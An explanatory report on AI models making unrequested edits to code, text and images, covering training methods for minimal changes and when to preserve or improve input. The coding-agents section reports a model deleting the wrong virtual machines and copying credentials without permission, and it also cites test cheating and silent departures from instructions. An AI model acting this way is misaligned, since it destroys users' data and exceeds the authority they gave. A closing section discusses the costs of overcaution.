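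*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even thousands of matches in fuzzing don't prove that a program's behaviour is unchanged, though a single mismatch proves that it has changed. The survey also notes that a model could preserve behaviour perfectly by returning the program untouched. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-Refactor and Code Taste therefore check both that the program still works and that its structure has changed as requested.

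### Coding agents that exceed the request

Besides editing code, a coding agent can run commands, delete files and use other computers. A reviewer can reject an unwanted line in a diff but may be unable to recover a deleted file.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers on a remote server). GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, could not find machines with those names. It chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

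OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. To estimate how often it happens, the company had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from the beginnings of real coding sessions by its staff, while another model simulated the tools. An automatic monitor graded the results. Sol did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5.

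The rates were low, with the highest at about one in 400 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a company that runs thousands of tasks a day would still have several incidents daily. The estimate comes from OpenAI's internal work, where staff often use the highest reasoning settings, so the rate for ordinary customers could differ. OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks.

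OpenAI also tested whether its models would overwrite changes a user had made to the same files. Earlier models had received extra instructions warning against this, whereas GPT-5.6 learned to avoid it during training. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a combined measure of finishing the task and preserving the user's work.

Later models seem to be more careful. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or take more access than it needed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that it more often stayed within the scope users had authorised. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. These tests measure harmful actions, not unnecessary code, so an agent could pass them all and still return a 60-line patch for a one-line bug.

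## Training code models to make smaller changes

Telling a model to preserve the original code reduces over-editing, but users have to remember to do so, and a strict instruction can make the model fix fewer bugs. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models to make small changes by default.

Zhu and colleagues worked with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They planted faults in 4,141 correct programs, as they had when testing existing models, but this time with up to ten faults per program instead of one or two.

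### A reward that subtracts unnecessary edits

For reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at repairing each program. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A repair that passed scored

r = 0.1 − E,

where E is the excess edit distance, which is 0 for a minimal patch and rises with unneeded changes. For the 50-token function in the previous section, the scores would be:

| Repair | Excess | Reward |
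|---|---|---|
| Minimal patch | 0 | 0.10 |
| Slightly larger patch that passes | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Any repair that fails | not used | −0.20 |
| Rewrite that passes | 0.62 | −0.52 |

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores less than a failed one. Training compares the attempts at each program and makes the above-average ones more likely. If half the attempts at a program fail and the other half pass with the rewrite, the average score is −0.36, so the failures are above average and training makes them more likely.

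One argument for this ordering is that tests catch a failed repair at once, whereas a rewrite that passes them may change behaviour that no test covers. Another is that every fault in the training programs had a small fix, so a rewrite was never the only way to succeed. But someone whose website is down would rather have a working rewrite than no repair.

Ranking failures above rewrites doesn't seem to have reduced successful repairs in this experiment. The model trained with the full reward fixed 78.2% of programs with new kinds of fault, compared with 73.5% for a model trained only to pass the tests. However, Zhu and colleagues did not report a version that kept the same penalty for large edits but scored failure much lower, such as −1. That comparison would show whether the ranking helps.

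### Four training methods compared

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three other methods: supervised fine-tuning on minimal patches, DPO preference training, and rejection-sampled fine-tuning. In the last method, the model wrote eight repairs per program and was then trained to imitate the three smallest that passed.

The researchers tested each model on the 14 kinds of fault used in training and on 20 others, such as replacing `break` with `continue` or `any` with `all`. They also used the LiveCodeBench test to measure how well each model could still write new programs. The original model scored 32.6% on it before this training.

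| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | Change on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

Supervised fine-tuning apparently taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage rather than to find bugs. The model made very few unnecessary edits when fixing new faults, but that result is misleading because it covers only the 46% of programs that the model fixed. The other three methods fixed about the same number of programs, but reinforcement learning did so with roughly half the unnecessary editing and no loss of general coding ability.

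A few of the "new" faults closely resemble ones from training. For example, swapping `min` and `max` appears in both lists. The models might therefore do worse on entirely unfamiliar faults.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one fault per program, preference training looked much less reliable, with a pass rate of 0.640 against the untrained model's 0.745. Reinforcement learning had a pass rate of 0.753 and an excess of 0.024, while rejection-sampled fine-tuning had a pass rate of 0.758 and an excess of 0.061. Reinforcement learning's advantage in the main test doesn't come from its larger number of attempts. With eight attempts per program instead of 16, its pass rate was 0.763 and its excess 0.030.

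### Other rewards, small adapters and real bugs

The reward strongly affected the size of the edits. A reward only for passing tests gave an average excess of 0.189, almost four times the 0.050 from the full reward. Adding a complexity penalty to the edit penalty gave 0.151, perhaps because the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs.

A reward based only on edit size did surprisingly well, with a pass rate of 0.775 and an excess of 0.070. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to their data, in which a correct answer is also a small edit. With ordinary bugs, a model can always make the smallest edit by changing nothing.

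They also tried training a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole model. The original weights W stay fixed, and the model uses

W + (α/r)BA,

where α is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are narrow matrices whose width, r, is the adapter's rank. If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an adapter of rank 64 would train 128,000 numbers instead of a million. At that rank, the excess was 0.051 and the pass rate 0.797, about the same as with full training. At rank 1, the excess was 0.166. The researchers conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference that a model can pick up cheaply, not a new coding skill.

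The preference for smaller changes carried over to bugs that people had made in real Java programs, although the model had trained on bugs planted in Python code. On bugs confined to one method, training reduced the average excess from 0.114 to 0.060 for the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.105 to 0.074 for a version with 14 billion. But the smaller model fixed only 7.4% of the bugs before training and 7.0% after, and the larger one fixed 14.9% before and 14.5% after. The averages therefore cover a small minority of the bugs, probably the easier ones.

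### PRepair: comparing working repairs with one another

Training a model only to pass tests can make over-editing worse. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, found this when they trained models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. As training went on, the models fixed more bugs but also rewrote more of each program.

In their alternative, PRepair, the model first creates its own training data by writing 32 broken versions of each correct program it is given. The researchers keep the four that differ most from one another, to avoid training on many copies of the same mistake, and discard any that still pass the tests. This gave them 10,242 broken programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog.

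The model then tries several repairs of each program. The edit cost of a repair is the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the broken program. A failed repair scores 0, and a working one scores

r = 1 − β σ((c − m) / s),

where c is its edit cost, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the edit costs of all the working repairs in the group, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty applies only if a large enough share of the group passes, for example 80%. Otherwise every working repair scores 1, so that the model first learns to fix the bug.

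With β at 0.05, a repair one standard deviation larger than average scores 0.963, and one equally far below average scores 0.987. The gap is small, but if every attempt passes, it is the only difference between their scores. Unlike the reward in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, this one always scores a working repair above a failed one. It also doesn't need a known minimal patch.

Ke and colleagues do need a reference repair to score the finished model. Their measure, fixₚ@k, estimates how often at least one of k attempts passes the tests with an edit cost no more than p times the reference's. If the reference changes two lines, fix₁ accepts up to two changed lines and fix₂ accepts up to four. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one attempt, the results were:

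| Training | Python: passed | Python: fix₁ | Verilog: passed | Verilog: fix₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for passing tests | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

After training with PRepair, nearly all the working Verilog repairs were as small as the reference repairs. This may be partly because the Verilog test resembles the training data, since both consist of bugs that models inserted into programs from the same collection. The Python result is more convincing because people planted the bugs in that test.

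The strength of the penalty mattered more than when it was applied. Penalising large edits from the start, regardless of how many attempts passed, gave almost the same Python results (90.7% passed, with a fix₁ of 81.7%). Raising the penalty strength, β, to 0.25 while keeping the 80% threshold lowered the pass rate to 88.8% and fix₁ to 77.9%.

Small edits can also make a model faster. Some coding tools guess that the next part of the output will match the input and have the model check several tokens at once. These guesses are right more often when the model copies most of the program. PRepair increased output speed by up to 15%, while training only on test results reduced it by up to 35%.

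### CROCODIL: editing another model's code

Programming teams often use more than one AI model, so a model may have to edit code that a different one wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. Five models each wrote their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects, then made the same requested changes to their own versions and to the others'. For each task, the researchers scaled the edit sizes so that the smallest edit by any of the five models was 0 and the largest was 1.

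The four open models usually changed their own code less than code by other models. Qwen3.5 35B, for instance, averaged 0.24 on its own functions and 0.38 on those by Olmo 3 7B. The difference was in this direction in 14 of 16 pairings but was statistically significant in only seven, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't show this pattern. The models also succeeded in writing different sets of functions, so the comparisons don't cover exactly the same tasks. The effect is probably real for some models, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

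Zhong and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 7B, which made the largest edits, on 355 tasks involving another model's code. They measured the size of an edit as

D = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1),

and used the reward

r = 1 / (1 + 0.33 D / D₀) × (0.2b + 0.4p + 0.4q).

D₀ is the size of the edit a human developer made for the same request. The value of b is 1 if the program builds and 0 if it doesn't, p is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and q is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

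A fully correct edit of the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, and one three times as large scores 0.50. If the model returns the function unchanged and the program still builds, the first factor is almost 1 and the second is 0.6, so the reward is about 0.6, which is more than the larger correct edit earns.

After training, the model's edits to other models' functions were on average less than half as large as before. Part of that reduction came from tasks that the original model, the trained model or both got wrong. On tasks that both solved, edits shrank by 26% to 42%, depending on which model had written the function. A strict prompt asking for minimal changes did not reliably shrink edits.

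The trained model also solved more tasks on other models' code, with the largest gain on Claude Haiku 4.5's functions (from 12.4% to 20.9%), but its success rate on its own code fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. Its best results came from making only the requested changes. One task needed only a new case in a list of processor types, but the untrained model also invented a type definition with invalid syntax, which broke the build.

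But the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of tasks, and in most of these the unchanged function did not build. It was especially likely to skip renamings. When asked to replace one error type with another throughout a function, it kept the old type and made an unrelated change. Zhong and colleagues blame the similarity reward for these failures. They trained a LoRA adapter, which a user could switch off for jobs it handles badly.

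### PAFT: giving more weight to unchanged code

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives every token of the corrected program the same weight. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, instead line up the broken and corrected programs and give extra weight to the tokens they share. The loss is

L = Σ wₜℓₜ / Σ wₜ,

where ℓₜ is the negative log-probability of the correct token at position t, and wₜ is 2 for a shared token and 1 for any other.

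Suppose a correct repair replaces `break` with `continue` and keeps the other 49 tokens. The new token has 2% of the corrected program's total weight in ordinary training, but about 1% in PAFT. PAFT puts more of the weight on the kept tokens because a model could start rewriting at any of them.

The researchers trained on 1,535 pairs of broken and corrected programs. They also presented small corrections before large ones and trained the model to predict the request as well as the answer. With those two features in place, changing only the weight on shared tokens gave these results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on real Java bugs:

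| Weight on shared tokens | Bugs fixed | Average edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| 4 | 8.2% | 106.9 |

A weight of 4 probably left too little of the training signal for the tokens that needed to change. Ordinary fine-tuning fixed 6.1% of the bugs, with an average edit of 93.5 characters. Asking the untrained model for a minimal change fixed 8.3%, with an average edit of 148.6 characters. Each average covers only the bugs that method fixed, so the averages come from partly different sets of bugs.

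PAFT improved repair on an unfamiliar set of bugs, but the supervised fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did badly on new faults. The difference may be due to the variety of PAFT's training examples, which include corrections of 1 to 119 lines. Zhu and colleagues used 14 kinds of mechanical damage.

### When a small edit is the wrong target

Each of these methods needs a standard for how large a change should be. Researchers can easily identify the minimal patch for a fault they planted, but not for a real bug. The size of a developer's edit is easier to find, but the developer may have changed too much or solved the problem in an unusual way. PAFT has only one corrected version of each program, so it treats an equally good alternative as a mistake. PRepair needs no reference during training, but if all the working repairs in a group are rewrites of the same size, it has no basis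 for choosing among them.

Large changes are sometimes necessary, such as when a programmer has to rename something in 30 places. Zhu and colleagues allow for this in principle by subtracting the size of a known patch. But their training examples had up to ten small faults, so the experiment provides little evidence about repairs that require a new design.

For problems in whole software projects, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends test results as the main reward when tests are available, with similarity only as a supplement. PRepair's reward follows this order of priority most closely, because it uses edit size only to choose between repairs that work.

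### Whole software projects

None of these four studies tested its trained model on repairs that span several files. The closest test is in *Refine After Generation*, where Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small model to shorten patches written by another system. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. Among 28 leading repair systems, the typical system's successful patches had 122% more changes than the developers' patches.

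To create training examples, the researchers had a language model pad out concise patches written by developers. They then trained the small model to recover the originals, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. In a fifth of the fine-tuning examples for this task, the patch was already concise and the model had to return it unchanged, so that it would also learn when to leave a patch alone.

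After training, the average patch across four repair systems made 4% more changes than the developer's, down from 242% more. The systems solved at least as many problems as before, and one solved 42 more. Prompting and other ways of shrinking the patches reduced the number of problems solved by between 49 and 217. Fine-tuning alone also cut too much from the patches, and direct preference optimization (DPO) was needed to keep them correct.

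Matching the developer's patch size may still be the wrong goal. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models working as coding agents. They removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests to see whether the patch still worked. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but 61% of the extra edits were new or altered tests and another 13% were documentation.

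Many teams would welcome those additions. In a sample of the patches, the added tests caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a model's patch were unnecessary by this measure, compared with about 14% in developers' patches. A reward based on total patch size would discourage useful tests as well as unnecessary code.

Results were less favourable on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

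Tests are also an imperfect guide to which code is necessary. Across all the developers' patches, the tests marked a third of the code blocks as unneeded. When Goel and colleagues automatically removed blocks that weren't needed to pass either the agent's tests or the project's existing ones, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of the blocks they removed were needed, and 11% of the patches stopped solving the problem. Asking the models to justify each change and drop any they couldn't justify broke only 1.8% of patches but found just 36% of the unneeded code.

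Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from training examples before fine-tuning, but they did not try this. Removing code solely because the tests pass without it could teach models to leave out important code that no test covers.

A reward can also depend on whether an edit is wanted rather than on its size. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training for a tool that suggests edits while a programmer types. In about a fifth of the examples for the first round of reinforcement learning, the right answer was to suggest nothing, and any edit scored 0. In the rest, automatic checks rejected invalid edits and a language model judged the others, which did not have to match the recorded answer. This method needs no minimal patch but relies on the judge, which did not reliably catch one kind of misplaced insertion until the developers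 added a second judge for it.

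## When a model should preserve its input and when it may improve it

Developers must decide which edits people want before they can reward those edits, but a short request often doesn't make this clear. Someone who types "fix this function" may want one line changed or a function they can rely on.

### Three policies

Under strict preservation, the model changes only what the person asked it to change. The best argument for this is that missing changes are easier to fix than unwanted ones. People can see what is missing and ask for it, but they have to find unwanted changes before they can undo them, and they have no particular reason to look. The owner also tends to have information the model lacks, such as why a contract repeats a clause.

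Improvement by purpose means working out what the person is trying to achieve and making the changes that serve that aim. Few requests list everything the person wants, and people go to experts partly to catch problems they would miss themselves. Beginners have the most to gain, because they often don't notice the faults they would want fixed.

Under a fix-and-report policy, a model makes the requested change, leaves other faults alone and tells the person about them. The person benefits from the model's knowledge but still decides whether to fix those faults. The drawback is that somebody has to read and understand the report.

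Three invented requests show where these policies come apart:

- A witness wants the typos fixed in a statement that reads, "At 9.15 I seen him get in the car, carying a bag. The car drove off at 9.05."
- A family wants a small, blurred photograph of their grandparents sharpened.
- A programmer wants a function repaired that should delete backups more than seven days old. It crashes because of a misspelled variable name. It also has a reversed comparison, so once it runs it will delete the newest backups and keep the old ones.

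| Policy | Witness statement | Photograph | Backup function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preservation | Corrects "carying" | Sharpens the picture and leaves the scratches and faded colour | Corrects the name, so the function now deletes the newest backups |
| Improvement by purpose | Also writes "I saw" and makes the times agree | Also removes the scratches, restores the colour and smooths the skin | Corrects both faults |
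| Fix and report | Corrects "carying" and points out that the times conflict | Sharpens the picture and warns that the facial detail is partly guesswork | Corrects the name and warns that the function will delete the wrong files |

Improvement by purpose fails badly on the witness statement. The conflicting times may show that the witness's memory is poor, and the court needs to know that. In England and Wales, the civil courts' Practice Direction 32 requires a statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, so "I seen" should stay too. Reporting the conflict is useful only if it is done neutrally. A note can flag the times for the witness to check, but if it includes 9.20 as a correction for the second one, the witness may adopt it. Once the witness has signed, even the misspelling "carying" should stay unless the witness initials the correction.

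For the photograph, a rule of strict preservation gives little guidance, because a sharper picture needs detail that the camera did not record. Which details the model may add depends on what the picture is for. In a framed print, invented but plausible hair and cloth do no harm, though relatives would notice if their grandmother's eyes changed shape. If the family hopes to identify a stranger in the background, the same kind of guess could lead them to the wrong person.

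Strict preservation does the most damage to the backups, because only the crash was stopping the second bug. Correcting both faults would usually be right, but another part of the program may already compensate for the reversed comparison, in which case correcting it would create the fault it was meant to remove. Fix and report works here if the programmer reads the warning before running the function, so the warning belongs above the code. If a coding agent is about to run the function itself, it should also wait for an answer before doing so.

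Fix and report is therefore the best default of the three, but it can't replace some understanding of the purpose.

### Restorers, editors and authors

People who repair buildings and old texts were arguing about whether to preserve or improve them long before AI models existed. The nineteenth-century French architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc held that restoring a building could mean giving it a complete form it had never had, and he designed a new spire for Notre-Dame in Paris. The English critic John Ruskin called restoration a lie. When fire destroyed the spire in 2019, restorers rebuilt Viollet-le-Duc's version, which had by then become part of what people wanted to preserve.

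The Venice Charter of 1964, an international statement of principles for conserving monuments, is closer to Ruskin's view. Under Article 9, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and any indispensable work beyond that point must be distinct from the original design. Article 12 requires replacements for missing parts to fit in with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that the restoration does not falsify the evidence. Article 16 requires every stage of the work to be documented.

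Painting restorers can meet both requirements of Article 12 with *tratteggio*, a technique developed in Italy in the 1940s. They fill a damaged area with fine vertical lines of colour, so the picture looks whole from a normal viewing distance but anyone can see up close which parts are new.

Read strictly, Article 9 would rule out generative enlargement, since the added detail is conjecture from the start. That seems too strict for digital files, because a model can work on a copy, whereas a restorer who repaints a fresco alters the only one there is. However, digital copies are much easier to share, and they often lose their documentation. For AI restoration, then, the rule that additions must be distinguishable matters more than the rule that restoration must stop where conjecture begins.

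Scholarly editors deal with conjecture by producing two kinds of text. A diplomatic transcription reproduces a manuscript as exactly as print allows, including its spelling mistakes. A critical edition corrects the text and records the changes in notes. The Text Encoding Initiative's widely used standard for digital editions lets an editor store both readings in one file, tagging the original as "sic" and the correction as "corr". A model that transcribes "prbolem" could record both spellings in the same way, and readers could choose which to see.

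Marking changes also limits the damage when an editor is wrong. In 1732 the classicist Richard Bentley published an edition of *Paradise Lost* based on the theory that someone had corrupted the blind Milton's text. Bentley wanted to replace Milton's "darkness visible" with "a transpicuous gloom". Readers ignored his proposals, which they could do because he put them in the margins and notes instead of rewriting the poem.

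Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to distortions or other changes to their work that would harm their honour or reputation. Authors keep this right even after selling the copyright, but countries apply it differently, and in the United States it is narrow.

Two cases show how this right can apply to well-meant improvements. In 1981 a Toronto shopping centre tied red Christmas ribbons around the necks of 60 sculpted geese by the artist Michael Snow. Snow sued under the equivalent right in Canadian law, and the court ordered the ribbons removed, even though the centre owned the sculpture. In 1991 France's highest civil court sided with the heirs of the director John Huston, who objected to the broadcast of a colourised version of his black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*.

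Article 6bis does not forbid every unrequested change. A corrected comma, for example, is unlikely to harm anyone's reputation. But the person who gives a model a photograph or a manuscript may not be the person who made it, which complicates the idea of serving the owner's purpose.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed.

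Askell and colleagues say that when Claude fixes a bug in code, it should point out any others it finds, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but should "not necessarily" fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way that seems wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The phrase "not necessarily" leaves room for judgement, which the document generally favours over fixed rules. It says clear rules make more sense where mistakes would be serious enough to make predictability critical. A witness statement seems to be such a case.

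OpenAI (2025) gave a firmer rule in its October 2025 Model Spec. When someone asks a model to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, the model should not change anything else. The example is a request to add type labels to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts from 0 and replaces it only with smaller numbers, so for a list of 3 and 5 it wrongly returns 0. The model should add the labels and leave the bug. It should mention the bug in a chat, but not when the output goes straight into another program.

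Silence makes sense there, because a stray sentence could break the program that receives the output. But it also means that nobody hears about the bug, which could be disastrous for the backup function. Developers can avoid this by giving the model a separate place for warnings, which their software can show to a person. The rule is only a default, so developers can override it.

Other parts of the same version cover tasks in which a model acts on its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the model to a consultant working within limits agreed with a client. The model must stay within those limits even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest, but it should ask if a wider scope would give much better results. OpenAI also wanted models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails might offer to archive them instead.

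OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, including on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how that version organises the guidance around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent", and explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what people want.

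This puts more weight on inferring a person's purpose, but the change may be modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the reorganised version with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

A company's written rules don't show whether its models follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. On the section about doing good work, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking was almost 30 percentage points. In the October 2025 version, that section includes the rule against unrequested changes, but it also covers factual errors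 and creativity, so the result doesn't show how well models follow that one rule. The prompts were simple and text-only, and Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

In the business-drafting test described earlier, Claude models often departed from their instructions without saying so. Under Claude's constitution, they should have voiced their concerns and then respected the user's wishes.

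### YouTube's sharpened Shorts

In the summer of 2025, some YouTubers noticed that their Shorts (short vertical videos) looked different from the files they had uploaded. Skin was smoother, and edges and folds in clothing were sharper. Rick Beato, a music YouTuber with more than five million subscribers, thought he almost seemed to be wearing make-up. The guitarist Rhett Shull complained that the result looked AI-generated, misrepresented him and could erode his audience's trust. Thomas Germain reported for the BBC that August that YouTube had told neither of them about the processing.

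Rene Ritchie, YouTube's liaison with creators, replied that the company was experimenting on selected Shorts, using "traditional machine learning" to reduce blur and noise and improve clarity. Ritchie said the process involved no generative AI or enlargement, and compared it to what a modern smartphone does while recording.

Shull objected to how he looked and to not having been asked. Both objections apply whether the software uses generative AI or older machine learning. The distinction still has some value, because a noise filter is less likely than a generative model to invent an object.

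The smartphone comparison is weak for a similar reason. People choose their phones, can often change the settings, and see the result before they post it. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, made this point to the BBC. YouTube altered the videos after their makers had approved them, and viewers could not tell who was responsible for the new look.

YouTube could have made the better argument that careful sharpening might bring a compressed video closer to the uploaded file, since every video site compresses uploads and this already changes the picture. The company has the uploads, so it could check this by comparing them with the processed videos. Ritchie's reply included no such comparison, and the creators' descriptions suggest that the processing did more than undo compression.

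In October 2025, YouTube announced a more careful approach to another feature, which uses AI to enlarge low-resolution videos for television screens. It promised to keep the original files, let creators opt out and let viewers choose the original resolution. YouTube still treats a creator's silence as consent, but the creator can at least find out about the change and reverse it.

### When exact preservation matters most

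A little arithmetic helps to show when a model should ask before making an extra change. Let p be the probability that the change is right, c the time lost if it is wrong, and a the time the owner needs to answer a question. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × c > a.

If a model is 95% likely to be right about a change and the owner can answer a question about it in a minute, the model should ask whenever a wrong change would waste more than 20 minutes. This assumes that the owner can recognise a wrong change. It also assumes that the model can estimate its own accuracy reliably, which is often doubtful.

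Evidence is the clearest case for exact preservation, because a wrong change can send someone to prison. Courts, doctors and historians also need the flaws in a document or picture, since they may use a hesitation, an inconsistency or a blur to judge how far to trust the rest. People don't always know in advance what will become evidence. The bystander whose clip was shown at Puloka's trial was just filming a fight. It is therefore sensible to keep the original even when nobody expects to need it.

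A hidden change does more harm than a visible one, such as a note beside a paragraph, because nobody corrects it. Readers can't see that a sharp digit in an enlarged photograph is a guess. The harm spreads when other people rely on the output without having seen the input, as most readers of a summary do.

A mistaken change does more harm when it is hard to undo. A programmer can reverse an edit in a minute if the previous version is on file, but nobody can unsend an email or recover a deleted backup that was the only copy.

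A change is also less likely to be right when nobody requested it, because the model has to be right both that it is an improvement and that this person would want it. Changing "I seen" to "I saw" in a witness's statement, for example, corrects the grammar but misreports what the witness said.

These conditions don't all require the same response. If the output will serve as evidence, that alone is enough reason to leave the content unchanged. If the only problem is that nobody asked for a change, the model can usually suggest it. When none of the conditions applies, as when someone asks for a livelier version of a party invitation, the model can rewrite every line.

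### Marks, copies and questions

Marking changes is the easiest safeguard for text and code, but marks help only if there are few enough to read. In a report with 400 marked changes, one altered figure is easy to miss, so a model should list changes that affect meaning first, separately from routine spelling corrections.

Marking a photograph is harder, because a sharpening model may alter every pixel. An app could shade the areas where the detail is least certain, or attach a record of the editing to the file. Content Credentials, an industry standard for such records, stores signed information about how someone made and edited an image. Many websites remove this information when people upload pictures, and screenshots don't keep it either, so a visible label lasts longer, though it is less detailed.

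A separate enhanced copy suits pictures, sound and anything with historical value. The model leaves the original unchanged and saves its version under a name such as "grandparents-AI-sharpened". Hospitals can likewise keep the unprocessed scan. Keeping both versions protects people who know the original exists, but not a stranger who finds only the enhanced version online, so the enhanced version also needs a label.

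It makes sense for a model to ask a specific question before making an edit that is large or hard to reverse. The programmer can answer in one word if the model writes, "Correcting the name will let this function run, and it will then delete backups less than seven days old. Should I reverse the comparison too?" This is much better than "Do you want me to make other improvements?", which doesn't tell the programmer what the problem is.

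People can also say in the request what the model may change. Instructions to preserve the original made code repairs smaller, and a writer can ask the model to correct only the spelling and list any other suggested changes separately. Developers shouldn't depend on such instructions, because the people most at risk from an unrequested change often don't know that it could happen.

### The costs of too much caution

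A model can also be too cautious. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and treat the risk of excessive caution as just as real as the risk of harm. A model that refuses to repair a torn photograph because it would have to guess at the missing corner protects nobody if the family only wants to hang the picture on a wall.

Minimal editing can also do too little for the people who need the most help. Someone applying for a job in a second language may want a letter that reads as though a native speaker wrote it, but ask for a grammar check because they don't know what to call that kind of edit. A strictly minimal edit would make every sentence correct but leave some awkward, and the employer may judge the applicant for that. Offering a smoother version alongside the minimal one would take little of the applicant's time.

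Asking too many questions defeats the purpose of asking. OpenAI warned that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. In the earlier formula, a then brings no benefit, because the owner no longer catches wrong changes. OpenAI therefore wanted models to assume that people have ordinary, reasonable goals and to skip unnecessary questions. Long lists of reported faults create the same problem. If the warning about the backups comes after eleven remarks on variable names, the programmer may never reach it.

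A model that stores people's preferences could ask fewer of these questions. A writer who always accepts smoother wording could get it without being asked each time. But a preference formed while writing birthday cards should not carry over to a witness statement, so the model still has to check what kind of document it has been given.
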